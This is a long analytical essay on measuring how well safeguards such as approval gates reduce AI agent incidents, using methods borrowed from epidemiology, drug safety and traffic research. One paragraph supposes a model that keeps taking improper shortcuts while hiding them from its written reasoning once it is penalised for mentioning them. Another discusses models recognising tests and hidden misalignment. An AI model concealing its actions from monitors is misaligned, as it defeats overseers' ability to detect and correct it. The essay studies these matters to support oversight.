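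Random sampling works well in hospitals because harm is common among their patients. Agent incidents are much rarer. If there were 50 incidents per million tasks, a random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain only half an incident on average. Auditors can instead sample more heavily from tasks that look risky, then weight each incident to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose that 20,000 of the non-adopters' 2 million tasks contain a warning sign, such as a large deletion or an action that somebody later reversed, and that these tasks include 60 of the 100 incidents. Auditors who read a quarter of them would expect to find 15 incidents and count each as four, which gives an estimate of 60. They also read 1% of the other tasks, which contain the remaining 40 incidents, and will most likely find either none or one. Each incident found there counts as 100, so the estimated total would be 60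 if they find none and 160 if they find one. The incidents without a warning sign therefore account for most of the uncertainty, even though there are fewer of them.

An audit also makes capture-recapture more reliable. If auditors choose tasks at random and do not know which incidents are in the company's log, their findings form a second list that depends on the first much less than customer complaints do. They should not search with the company's own monitoring software, because they would miss the same incidents it missed. Even careful auditors overlook some incidents. The case-note reviewers in the study by Sari and colleagues missed 21 that staff had reported. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records* describes record review as the method researchers consider most useful for estimating rates of harm, but also as slow, laborious and expensive.

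### Modelling how incidents enter the record

An analyst who cannot audit every company may try to predict recording from what is known about each one, such as how many people read its logs or whether it has a disclosure policy. The model has one part for the incident rate and another for the recording probability:

recorded incidents per task = exp(a + b × gate + c × maturity) × exp(d + e × gate + f × staff)

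Here b is the gate's effect on incidents, e is its effect on recording, and "staff" is the number of people who read the logs. The second part is a probability, so it must stay below 1. Multiplying the two parts adds their exponents, so the gate appears only as (b + e) × gate, and the analyst can estimate b + e but not b alone. The number of log readers is more useful because it affects recording but probably not how many incidents happen.

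In the example, the recorded rate ratio after adjustment for maturity is 2.0, the product of the gate's effect (0.5) and better recording (4). Suppose that the number of log readers explains a factor of two of the recording advantage. Adjusting for it reduces the ratio to 1.0, which makes the gate appear useless because the remaining factor of two from better recording cancels the gate's effect.

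Software may still produce separate estimates of b and e if the analyst chooses a different curve for the recording probability, such as one that levels off near 100%. Those estimates then depend on the shape of the curve, which nobody has checked against real incidents. A better approach is to audit some of the companies and use the model to extend the results to the rest. This assumes that companies with the same measured characteristics record the same share of incidents. The hospital data are a reason for caution, because encouragement had a correlation of 0.26 with reporting and so accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reporting between hospitals.

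Some variables meant to measure reporting also change with the number of actual incidents. Abraham and colleagues adjusted their counts of deepfake incidents for the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to remove increases caused by public attention. But a real wave of deepfake fraud would also make people search for the word, so the adjustment could remove part of a real increase. Abraham and colleagues concluded that such models are inadequate for judging risk unless experts interpret them.

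A simpler check is possible when records show who found each incident. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* describes a study of 2,618 participants in family-support programmes, whose staff might report abuse that nobody else would have seen. Over three years, 27% of the children were named in a new official report. Excluding reports made only by programme staff lowered the figure to 26%, so closer watching made little difference to the reported rate in this case.

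The same check might show that only the gate's reviewers found 12 of the adopters' 32 recorded incidents. Excluding those 12 would lower the adopters' recorded rate to 5 per million tasks, the same as the non-adopters'. But this removes too many incidents if someone else would eventually have found some of them, and it doesn't correct for any other differences in how the two groups record incidents.

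If no such records exist, the analyst can at least compare how closely the two groups checked for incidents. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* recommends comparing how many tests each group of patients had during follow-up. For agents, the equivalent would be the number of log reviews per 1,000 tasks. A large difference may indicate surveillance bias, but the analyst should not restrict the analysis to teams with many reviews, because the reviews happen after the gate is in place.

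### When detection changes over time

A sensitivity figure can go out of date quickly. According to TechTarget, the inspector general's 2012 report found that American hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, compared with 49% in the later study. If the true amount of harm had stayed the same and both studies had measured capture the same way, the hospitals' own counts would have risen by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6, depending on how the unclear cases are counted.

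Surveillance can also reduce harm, because staff learn from the cases it detects. According to *Beyond the operating room*, better case-finding raises the number of recorded infections, but this rise tends to fade over the years. A company that starts monitoring its agents might likewise see its incident count rise and then fall, so an evaluation that stopped after six months could miss the benefit.

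Detection can also get worse. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to check the alerts from automatic monitors, which becomes harder as the number of alerts grows. If a team can check 1,000 alerts a week and growing use of the agent raises the number from 1,000 to 2,000, half go unchecked. The team may then find the same number of incidents as before while the true number doubles.

A safeguard can also hide the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Suppose a model takes 100 improper shortcuts and mentions 80 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. If the model now takes 90 shortcuts but mentions only 20, the number mentioned has fallen by 75% and the true number by 10%. An analyst who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would greatly overstate the benefit of the penalty.

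Outsiders have little chance to check how much a developer misses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals that their developer did not intend) that the company does not know about. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this part of the report for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not independently measure how much the company's monitoring misses.

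A company could measure its detection rate by planting examples of misbehaviour, if it repeated the tests whenever its models or monitors changed. The tests would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to plant, and a model that recognised a test might behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

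## Comparing types of incident within one stream of reports

Measuring how many incidents an organisation misses is slow and expensive. An analyst can sometimes avoid this measurement by finding a second type of incident that the same people record about as completely, but that the safeguard cannot affect. In the approval-gate example, the 32 and 10 recorded incidents all came from irreversible actions, which the gate covers. Suppose the companies also recorded incidents from actions that never go to a reviewer, such as an agent giving a colleague the wrong sales figures.

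| Recorded incidents | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| From irreversible actions | 32 | 10 |
| Of other kinds | 128 | 20 |

The odds ratio compares the mix of incidents in the two groups:

(32/128) / (10/20) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5

This is the gate's true effect, and the calculation uses no task counts, recording probabilities or measure of security maturity. It works because the same distortions affect both rows of the table. Adopters have 6.4 times as many recorded incidents of other kinds as non-adopters, which is the product of the factors for exposure (2), recording (4) and maturity (0.8). For irreversible actions, the gate halves this ratio to 3.2. Dividing 3.2 by 6.4 cancels the three shared factors and leaves the gate's effect of 0.5.

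The comparison removes a distortion only if it is equally large for both types of incident. Adopters can record four times as large a share of their incidents as non-adopters do, provided they do so for both types. But if their agents also took twice as many irreversible actions per task, the ratio would rise to 1.0 and the gate would appear useless. Differences in maturity may not cancel either. If the adopters' better security consisted of tighter permissions to delete data, it would not prevent other kinds of incident, such as wrong sales figures. Adopters would then have recorded 160 of these other incidents, and the ratio would be 0.4.

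### Vaccines and the test-negative design

Vaccinated people tend to see doctors more often than unvaccinated people, so doctors find more of their infections. The test-negative design deals with this by studying only people who have already gone to a doctor with similar symptoms. For influenza, researchers test everyone who arrives with a flu-like illness. Patients who test positive are the cases, and patients who test negative are the controls. Vaccine effectiveness is 1 minus the odds ratio for vaccination, comparing cases with controls. *The test-negative design* (De Serres, Skowronski and colleagues, 2013) traces the first published estimates using this method to Canada in 2005.

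Ozasa and Fukushima (2019), in *Test-Negative Design Reduces Confounding by Healthcare-Seeking Attitude in Case-Control Studies*, show why care-seeking cancels. Let Pv be the probability that a vaccinated person with symptoms sees a doctor, and Pu the same probability for an unvaccinated person. F is the number of people ill with flu and N the number ill with something else. The odds ratio among patients is then:

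[(Pv × Fv) / (Pu × Fu)] / [(Pv × Nv) / (Pu × Nu)] = (Fv / Fu) / (Nv / Nu)

Pv is the same in both places because people decide whether to see a doctor before they know which infection they have. If the vaccine has no effect on other infections, and the two groups are otherwise equally likely to catch them, Nv/Nu reflects the ratio of vaccinated to unvaccinated people. The odds ratio then measures how much the vaccine changes the risk of flu.

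Liang, Driscoll and colleagues (2022), in *Typhoid conjugate vaccine effectiveness in Malawi*, tested the design on data from a randomised trial that had already estimated the vaccine's effectiveness. Of 27,882 children, half had received a typhoid vaccine and half a meningitis vaccine. Blood tests confirmed typhoid in 16 children from the first group and 81 from the second, while 3,087 and 3,079 respectively had a fever and tested negative. The odds ratio is (16/81) / (3,087/3,079) = 0.197, which gives an effectiveness of 80.3%, compared with the trial's own estimate of 80.4%.

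The match is weaker evidence for the design than it looks, because random assignment had already made the two groups alike in size and in how readily parents took a sick child to a clinic. That left almost nothing for the design to correct. The study does establish that the vaccine had no noticeable effect on other fevers, which the design has to assume. De Serres and colleagues got similarly close matches from trials of a flu vaccine, but they caution that bias remains a problem in studies without randomisation.

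*Validity of influenza vaccine effectiveness calculations using a test-negative design in Thailand* (Zeno, Praphasiri and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test, with 4,709 patients who had chosen for themselves whether to be vaccinated. The vaccinated patients had made a median of eight health-care visits in the previous year, compared with four for the unvaccinated. The standard estimate of effectiveness was 36.9%, and adjusting for earlier visits lowered it to 32.4%. Other changes, such as checking vaccination records more thoroughly, gave estimates of up to 42.8%. These differences are small beside the uncertainty in the standard estimate, which ran from 13.5% to 53.9%. The number of visits is also a crude measure of care-seeking, because ill people make more of them. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* points out that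 bias can remain when researchers only partly observe care-seeking.

The design is harder to apply to AI agents, because the person who reports an incident usually knows what type it is. An employee may tell the security team at once about a missing customer table but not report a wrong sales figure. The analyst should therefore look for two types of incident that seem the same to the person reporting them. For example, a customer complains that an order has vanished. The company investigates and finds that an agent either deleted the order, which a gate could have prevented, or filed it under the wrong account, which anybody can reverse. The customer could not have known which had happened, so the decision to complain should not depend on it.

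The investigation then serves the same purpose as the blood test, and the company has to investigate either every complaint or a random sample. Ozasa and Fukushima warn that the vaccine can look more effective than it is when doctors favour testing patients who seem likely to have flu. A company that investigated only expensive losses could introduce a similar bias.

### Drug side effects and the reporting odds ratio

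Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, usually without knowing how many people took each drug or how many side effects went unreported. They look for drugs whose reports contain an unusually large share of one reaction:

| Reports | Reaction of interest | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d)

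*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) gives an example from British data. Of 55 reports about rifabutin, an antibiotic, 41 concerned uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, compared with 754 of 592,712 reports about all other drugs. The reporting odds ratio is (41/14) / (754/591,958), or about 2,300. Ordinary differences in reporting could hardly explain a ratio that large, but they could easily turn a true ratio of 0.5 for a safeguard into 0.75 or 1.

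Evans and colleagues used a simpler measure, the proportional reporting ratio, which compares shares of all reports. For the approval gate, irreversible actions account for 32 of the adopters' 160 incidents (20%) and 10 of the non-adopters' 30 (33%). The ratio of these shares is 0.6, which understates the gate's effect because the totals include the incidents the gate is supposed to reduce. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) recommends treating the reports as a case-control study with the other reactions as controls, which leads to the odds ratio.

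Under-reporting does not always bias the result, as van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, showed. In the gate example, write A for incidents from irreversible actions and B for the others, with p as the recording probability:

observed ratio = true ratio × [p(A, adopters) × p(B, non-adopters)] / [p(B, adopters) × p(A, non-adopters)]

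The bracketed terms cancel if one group records a proportionally smaller share of every type of incident, or if both groups miss the same type to the same degree. They do not cancel if one group is unusually good or bad at recording a particular type.

The ratio's uncertainty depends on all four counts. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of side effects from cancer drugs, uses the standard formula. For the gate it gives:

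standard error = √(1/32 + 1/128 + 1/10 + 1/20) = 0.435

95% interval = exp(ln 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.435) = 0.21 to 1.17

So the records are consistent with the gate preventing almost four-fifths of incidents or making them slightly more common. The non-adopters' ten incidents from irreversible actions account for over half of the variance, so collecting more reports from adopters would hardly narrow this range.

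### Striking and struck cars

Traffic researchers often have crash reports but no mileage. Since the 1960s they have estimated exposure from the crashes themselves, a method known as quasi-induced exposure. When one car runs into the back of another, the driver in front is usually not to blame, so the struck cars should be roughly a random sample of the cars on the road. For a safety device, the calculation is:

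ratio = (striking cars with the device / struck cars with it) / (striking cars without it / struck cars without it)

Fildes, Keall and colleagues (2015) used this approach in *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes*. They pooled crash data from several countries and found that cars with automatic braking had 38% fewer rear-end crashes than similar cars without it. One report normally covers both cars in a crash, so much of the under-reporting cancels out of the ratio, as mileage does. But automatic braking can also make a crash too mild for anybody to report, which would change the ratio just as preventing the crash would.

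The comparison also fails if the device changes the risk of being struck. *Antilock brakes and risk of front and rear impact in two-vehicle crashes* (Evans and Gerrish, 1996) found that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. An analyst who used the number of cars hit from behind to measure exposure would get 0.68/1.30 = 0.52 and conclude that the brakes prevented 48% of front impacts instead of 32%.

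For agents, an outage at a cloud provider could serve the same purpose as the rear-end crash, because it interrupts whichever tasks are running. If an outage cut off 600 tasks at adopters and 300 at non-adopters that use the same provider, adopters probably run about twice as many tasks. Dividing the raw ratio of 3.2 by 2 gives 1.6, the same result as dividing by the actual number of tasks. This corrects only for exposure. Servers log interruptions automatically, so the outage counts can't be used to correct for differences in how well companies notice a deleted table.

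### Comparing a company with itself

Self-controlled studies compare each person or organisation with itself at different times, so that whatever stays constant cancels. Maclure introduced one version, the case-crossover design, in 1991 to study brief exposures that might trigger an event. Researchers compare the period just before the event with an earlier control period for the same person. Only people exposed in one period but not the other affect the estimate:

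ratio = people exposed only just before the event / people exposed only in the control period

*Association between cellular-telephone calls and motor vehicle collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997) studied 699 drivers who owned a mobile phone and had been in a collision. Phone records showed that 157 had used the phone in the ten minutes before the crash but not at the same time the day before. Another 24 had used it at that time the day before but not in the ten minutes before the crash. The ratio, 157/24 = 6.5, is an estimate of the relative risk of a collision when using a phone. Some of the drivers had not been driving at that time the day before, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 4.3.

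An analyst could use the same method to study engineers who bypass an approval gate. Suppose that for 24 incidents, the gate was off in the hour before the incident but on in the same hour a week earlier, and that for eight incidents the reverse was true. Bypassing the gate would appear to triple the risk of an incident. As with the drivers, the analyst would have to check that the agent was running, and doing similar work, in both hours.

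The self-controlled case series, which Farrington developed in 1995 to study vaccine side effects, uses the whole observation period instead of two short windows. Suppose a team's agents cause λ incidents per task without the gate, the team records a share p of them, and the gate multiplies the rate by θ. The team runs E₀ tasks without the gate and E₁ with it. Of all the incidents it records, the expected share from tasks with the gate is:

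θλpE₁ / (λpE₀ + θλpE₁) = θE₁ / (E₀ + θE₁)

Both λ and p cancel, so the same analysis can include careless and careful teams, or secretive and open ones. Teams with no recorded incidents drop out. The estimate depends on when each team's incidents happened, not how many it had, so dropping these teams does not hide the gate's effect as it would in a comparison between teams. Smeeth, Thomas and colleagues (2004) applied the method in *Risk of myocardial infarction and stroke after acute infection or vaccination* to 20,486 people who had had a first heart attack. In the three days after a diagnosis of a respiratory infection, their rate of heart attacks was 4.95 times their own usual rate.

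Factors that change over time do not cancel. If a team switches on the gate after a run of bad luck, it will have had unusually many incidents just before the switch, and the gate will seem to have ended them. The design works best for safeguards that switch on and off repeatedly, such as a gate that operates only while reviewers are at work, provided that agents do similar jobs at night. The analyst can also calculate the change within each team for both types of incident and divide one change by the other. This removes, for example, the effect of a new logging system that improved the recording of both types equally.

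### How the ratio goes wrong

Reviewers at an approval gate look closely at deletions and payments, so the gate may improve the recording of exactly the incidents it is supposed to prevent. Suppose it raises the adopters' recording probability for these from 40% to 60% and leaves the other types at 40%. Adopters then record 48 of their 80 incidents from irreversible actions instead of 32:

(48/128) / (10/20) = 0.75

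The gate still prevents half of these incidents, but now appears to prevent only a quarter. If the recording probability were 80%, the ratio would be 1.0. Comparing each team before and after it adopts the gate would not help, because recording improves at the same time. It would be better to count only incidents discovered independently of the gate, such as through customer complaints.

Publicity can also increase reports of one type of incident. *Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis*, a study of drugs and bile-duct inflammation, lists such "stimulated reporting" among its reasons for treating high ratios as hypotheses rather than evidence of cause. If a news story about deleted databases doubles the recording of such incidents in both groups, the ratio stays at 0.5. If it doubles recording only among non-adopters, who had overlooked more to begin with,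 the ratio falls to 0.25. The two groups' reports should at least cover the same months.

Reporting rules can distort the comparison more than publicity can. Gailmard and colleagues recommend initially requiring AI developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events, and leaving reports of milder harm voluntary. This sensibly limits paperwork, but it could ruin a comparison between a severe type of incident and a mild one. Suppose a new duty to report irreversible losses raises the non-adopters' probability of recording them from 10% to 40%, while their voluntary reporting of other incidents stays at 10%. The ratio becomes (32/128) / (40/20) = 0.125, and the gate appears to prevent almost 90% of incidents. The two types compared should therefore be either both mandatory to report or both voluntary.

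The safeguard may affect the comparison type too, as antilock brakes did. If reviewers also notice wrong sales figures while checking a payment, and prevent a fifth of the other incidents, the ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. If agents avoid the gate by doing more work that needs no approval, and other incidents rise by a quarter, the ratio falls to 0.4. The analyst therefore needs a comparison type similar enough to attract the same reporting but unaffected by the safeguard. These two requirements often conflict.

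False positives distort the ratio more than missed cases do, as De Serres and colleagues note of the test-negative design. If both groups mislabel 10% of their incidents from irreversible actions as something else, the ratio only rises from 0.5 to 0.51. If they instead mislabel 10% of their other incidents as irreversible, it rises to 0.58, because there are more of those incidents. Errors in only one group can be worse. Adopters can consult an approval log when they classify incidents, but non-adopters have none. If non-adopters mislabel a fifth of their irreversible incidents and adopters mislabel none, the ratio rises to 0.69.

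Some incidents belong to both types, such as when an agent deletes a table and then reports the wrong sales total. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* describes a rule for drug reports that mention both the reaction of interest and another reaction, which is to count them only towards the reaction of interest. Whatever the rule, the person who applies it should not know which companies have the gate.

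### Which AI records have enough detail

Companies' internal logs are the best source, if staff record minor incidents as well as serious ones and describe what the agent did. Crash reports for self-driving cars are the most promising public source. The federal reports don't include mileage, but this matters less if the analyst uses the number of self-driving cars struck by other drivers to measure exposure. The analyst would still need to know which cars had which version of a safeguard. Since June 2025, operators often don't have to report a minor bump if another driver hits their car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars could rise after that date even if the crashes themselves didn't change. Counting only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments avoids this problem.

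The AI Incident Database would not be suitable for estimating the effect of the approval gate. An analyst would need to sort its entries by type of incident and by whether a gate was in place. The type is sometimes clear, because Atherton and McGregor ask editors in their guide to describe the authority that an agent exercised, such as deleting files or starting transactions. But the guide excludes most errors that nobody acted on, so the database omits many of the minor incidents that could serve as a comparison. It also has no field for whether a person had to approve the action.

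The Agent Incident Registry sorts its records by how much approval a system needed, but only two of the approval-gated records discussed earlier came from failures or attacks in the field. Even if one of those two involved an irreversible action and the other did not, and the registry had unlimited records of agents without an approval gate, the 95% interval would extend from one-sixteenth of the estimate to 16 times it.

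An analyst has a better chance of estimating a safeguard's effect from the AIID when the safeguard belongs to a named product. Suppose the developer of an image generator adds a filter against sexual deepfakes of real people. The analyst could compare incidents involving such deepfakes with incidents involving other harmful images from the same product, then make the same comparison for a rival product without the filter. The guide has tags for products and for deepfake technology, so some of the sorting is already done. However, editors are not allowed to guess which product made an image when the source does not name it, and a filter that leaves a visible watermark would make its product easier to name than the rival. Editors also expanded the list of tags in October 2026 without requiring anyone to retag older entries, so the analyst would have to reclassify those by hand.

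The database's reliance on a few contributors could also bias the comparison. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents by May 2024. This does not bias the comparison if a contributor collects deepfakes from every product, but it does if they follow only one developer's. Adding entries from AIAAIC would bring in more contributors, but AIAAIC has different rules. Agarwal and Nene found that the two catalogues shared only six fields, and that AIAAIC included disputes, such as one over the images Adobe used to train its Firefly model, that may not count as incidents under other definitions. If one catalogue supplied most of the deepfakes and the other most of the comparison cases, the ratio would partly reflect differences in what their editors include.

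## Adjusting for an organisation's overall security maturity

Comparing two types of incident cancels out security maturity only if better security reduces both types equally. If it doesn't, the analyst has to compare organisations with equal security maturity, which requires a way to measure it. The analyst also has to consider how strongly each organisation attracts attackers, because this can bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

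### Who adopts safeguards, and why

Careful organisations adopt more safeguards and would have fewer incidents anyway, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. But organisations also adopt safeguards because attackers have already hit them or are likely to. These organisations tend to have more incidents, which makes the safeguards look worse than they are. Epidemiologists call this second bias confounding by indication, because a doctor's reason for prescribing a drug (the "indication") is often a sign that the patient is at higher risk. For example, people who take heart drugs may have more heart attacks than people who don't, even if the drugs work.

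This bias can completely hide the benefit of a good safeguard. Suppose agents handling payments cause 120 incidents per million tasks without an approval gate, other agents cause 30, and the gate halves both rates. If payment agents run 80% of the tasks with a gate but only 20% of the tasks without one, the overall rates are 51 per million with the gate and 48 without it, so the gate appears slightly harmful.

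*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, gives the example of financial firms, which invest in the best controls but still have many incidents because attackers target them more. The timing of investment also matters. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues) cites two studies of American hospitals. The first found that hospitals that invested in security had more breaches. The second separated hospitals that invested before a breach from those that invested afterwards, and found that those that invested before were less likely to have a breach later.

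### Comparing like with like

In the approval-gate example, mature companies have 30 incidents per million tasks without the gate, and other companies have 60. Mature companies run two-thirds of the adopters' tasks but only one-third of the non-adopters', so adopters would have had 40 incidents per million tasks without the gate, compared with 50 for non-adopters. These figures count true incidents because the analyst has already corrected for recording.

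| | Tasks with the gate | Incidents per million | Tasks without the gate | Incidents per million | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature companies | 2.67 million | 15 | 0.67 million | 30 | 0.5 |
| Other companies | 1.33 million | 30 | 1.33 million | 60 | 0.5 |
| All companies | 4 million | 20 | 2 million | 50 | 0.4 |

The simplest correction is stratification, which means comparing companies only with others of the same maturity. The ratio is 0.5 in both groups, the gate's true effect, although it is 0.4 when the groups are pooled. To get a single figure, the analyst can apply the non-adopters' rates to the adopters' mix of companies:

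(2/3 × 30) + (1/3 × 60) = 40

The adopters' actual rate of 20, divided by 40, gives 0.5.

Stratification becomes impractical when there are many characteristics to adjust for. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 groups, most of them empty. Regression gets around this by assuming that each characteristic changes the rate by the same proportion in every kind of company:

log(incidents per task) = a + b × gate + c × maturity + d × riskiness of the work

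The adjusted rate ratio for the gate is exp(b). In the example, the assumption is correct and the regression would give 0.5. If the gate worked only at mature companies, the regression would give an average that was wrong for both groups, unless the analyst added a term that let the effect vary with maturity.

A propensity score is the probability that an organisation with given characteristics adopts the safeguard. Here, the gate covers 80% of mature companies' tasks and 50% of other companies' tasks. The analyst gives each non-adopter a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is its propensity score. Mature non-adopters therefore count four times (0.8/0.2) and other non-adopters count once (0.5/0.5). The mature non-adopters' 20 incidents become 80 and the others' 80 are unchanged, for a total of 160 incidents in 4 million weighted tasks. The rate is again 40 per million, and the ratio is 0.5.

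Propensity scores let the analyst choose the model and check that the weighted groups look alike before seeing any incident data, which makes it harder to pick a model because of the result it gives. The weights also show when the comparison is fragile. If 98% of mature companies' tasks had the gate, each mature non-adopter would count 49 times, and one company's bad year could decide the result.

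All three methods correct only for characteristics in the data. If mature companies also hire better engineers and nothing in the data reflects this, the bias remains.

### When the measure of maturity is poor

A rough measure of maturity removes less of the bias than one might expect. Suppose a questionnaire puts 20% of each group's tasks in the wrong maturity group, for adopters and non-adopters alike. Among the tasks it labels mature, the rate is then 16.7 per million with the gate and 40 without it. Among the rest, the rates are 25 and 56.7. Applying the non-adopters' rates to the adopters' new mix gives:

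20 / (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 56.7) = 0.43

A questionnaire that classifies 80% of tasks correctly moves the ratio only from 0.40 to 0.43, which removes less than a third of the bias. One that classifies 90% correctly would move it to 0.46.

Answers may also depend on who fills in the questionnaire. In a survey of German firms, IT staff rated their firm's security higher than other respondents did (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022, *More Security, less Harm?*). IT staff may know more about it, or they may be overrating their own work. Either way, if adopters usually pass the questionnaire to IT and non-adopters to a director, the scores will differ even where security is the same.

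The maturity score should not include the gate itself. If it did, a non-adopter that scored 10 out of 20 would have one more of the other measures than an adopter with the same score. The analyst would then be comparing the gate with a different safeguard, and the gate would look less useful than it is.

### Security as a hidden factor

Combining many weak measures can give a better one. Woods and Böhme propose a causal model in which threat leads to harm, security weakens that link, and exposure strengthens it. Exposure includes the amount of use, the number of ways into a system, and how much there is worth stealing. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, describes a fuller version with two stages, in which security and exposure affect both whether an attack compromises a system and how much harm a compromise causes.

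Security and threat are latent (hidden) factors in this model, and the analyst infers them from indicators such as open network ports or the speed of software updates. The arrows run from the hidden factors to the indicators, so an indicator need not prevent anything itself. Hiding the version number of a web server may not stop many attacks, but a company that does it probably takes other precautions too.

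For a single factor, each indicator is partly signal and partly noise:

indicator = loading × hidden security level + noise

An indicator's loading is how strongly it reflects the hidden level. Averaging several indicators reduces the noise. If k indicators each have a correlation of r with one another, the share of variation in their average that comes from the hidden level is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.2, this share rises from 20% for one indicator to 79% for the average of 15.

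*Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017) shows why single indicators are risky. The researchers studied 1,259 companies that host many websites on shared servers, and first tried to explain the number of phishing sites at each company directly. After adjusting for company size, they found more phishing where more websites ran outdated versions of publishing software such as WordPress. But the association reversed when they also adjusted for how many websites ran such software at all and how many hid the version number. Websites with publishing software are more complex and attract more attacks, whether or not the software is up to date.

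They then combined 15 indicators from 442,684 websites and found four hidden factors instead of one: content security, webmaster security, infrastructure security and application security. Companies in the top tenth for application security had about a quarter as many phishing incidents as those in the bottom tenth. That comparison may mix security with exposure, because their scale rates a website with no publishing software as more secure than one whose publishing software is up to date. The four factors also suggest that a single maturity score can hide important differences, since a company may be good at updating its servers but bad at controlling what its AI agents can delete.

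*Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Böhme, 2021), which summarises the same research programme, reports that indicators of exposure explain more of the variation in outcomes than indicators of preventive security. This suggests that analysts studying AI agents should record how many tasks the agents run, what they can access and how much money they handle before putting much effort into refining a maturity score.

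Woods and Böhme's model is better suited to adjusting for general security than to evaluating one safeguard. If the approval gate is just another indicator of the hidden security level, it has no effect of its own in the model. To evaluate the gate, the analyst has to add a separate arrow from it to incidents and estimate the hidden security level from other measures.

The choice of organisations to study matters as much as the choice of model. Von Skarczinski and colleagues applied a version of the model to 493 firms and found that those with more advanced security had less system disruption from their worst incident. But every firm in the analysis had already lost money to an incident, so the result is about how severe incidents are and doesn't show whether security prevents them.

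### Comparing products within one company

If a company runs some agents with a gate and others without one, the analyst can compare the two groups without measuring the company's overall maturity, because both share the same security team, password rules and backups. A regression can do this for many companies at once by giving each its own baseline incident rate, known as a fixed effect.

However, this can make confounding by indication worse. A company that can afford only one gate will probably put it on its most dangerous agent. With the rates used earlier, a payment agent with a gate would have 60 incidents per million tasks and a document agent without one would have 30, so the gate would appear to double the incident rate. A fairer comparison would use the same agent in two departments that do similar work.

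Teams within a company can also differ in maturity. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that the hosting company accounted for only 27% of the variation between websites in infrastructure security and 20% in application security, the two factors that hosts influenced most. Websites at the same host belong to separate customers, so teams at one AI company probably differ less than those websites do. But the analyst should still check whether the teams with the gate also have the best engineers.

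### Using a government directive as an instrument

An instrumental variable can be used to estimate a safeguard's effect despite unmeasured confounders. It affects whether organisations adopt the safeguard but has no other connection with their incidents. In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider offers a free approval gate to a randomly chosen half of its customers. Among customers who receive the offer, 60% adopt a gate and there are 35 incidents per million tasks. Among the rest, 20% adopt one and there are 45 incidents per million tasks.

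The analyst compares customers by whether they received the offer, not by whether they adopted a gate. Because the offer was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The offer raised adoption by 40 percentage points and reduced incidents by 10 per million tasks, so the effect of the gate is:

10 / 0.4 = 25 fewer incidents per million tasks

For simplicity, this assumes that every customer runs the same number of tasks. The result applies to customers who adopt a gate because of the offer. It would be wrong if the offer also included free security training, since the training could also prevent incidents.

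Gandal and colleagues used this approach without a random offer. Israel's statistics bureau had surveyed 2,020 businesses in 2020 and 2021 for the National Cyber Directorate. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of the directorate's 2017 security guidance. The bureau asked each firm which of 20 precautions it took and whether it "had to handle" a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Of the 993 firms, 46% said they had.

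In an ordinary regression, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3-point higher probability of handling an attack, even after adjustment for characteristics such as size, revenue and industry. Gandal and colleagues then used an instrument, whether a firm reported fully implementing the guidance, as 384 had. With this instrument, each additional precaution lowered the probability by 4.7 points. For large, high-revenue firms that used cloud services and sold online, they estimate that taking six basic precautions together (strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption) reduces the risk from 80% to 42%.

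The regression tables show how this 38-point drop arises. After adjustment, firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 points more likely to take all six precautions and about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack:

0.058 / 0.154 = 0.38

The method therefore multiplies a modest difference, and any error in it, by 6.5. If 3 of the 5.8 points arose because implementing the guidance prevented incidents other than through the precautions, the estimated effect of the precautions would fall from 38 points to 18.

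There is good reason to suspect that the instrument also affects risk in other ways. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is "vigilant", which is close to being security-mature. A vigilant firm may also configure its precautions better, give fewer people access to sensitive systems and train its staff more. The instrument would then include the confounder it is supposed to avoid. The survey's other 14 precautions are one visible way it could affect risk. Firms that took all six basic precautions took 18 of the 20 on average, while the others took 13. Gandal and colleagues estimated that going from 13 precautions to 18 reduced the risk for the same kind of firm only from 81% to 58%.

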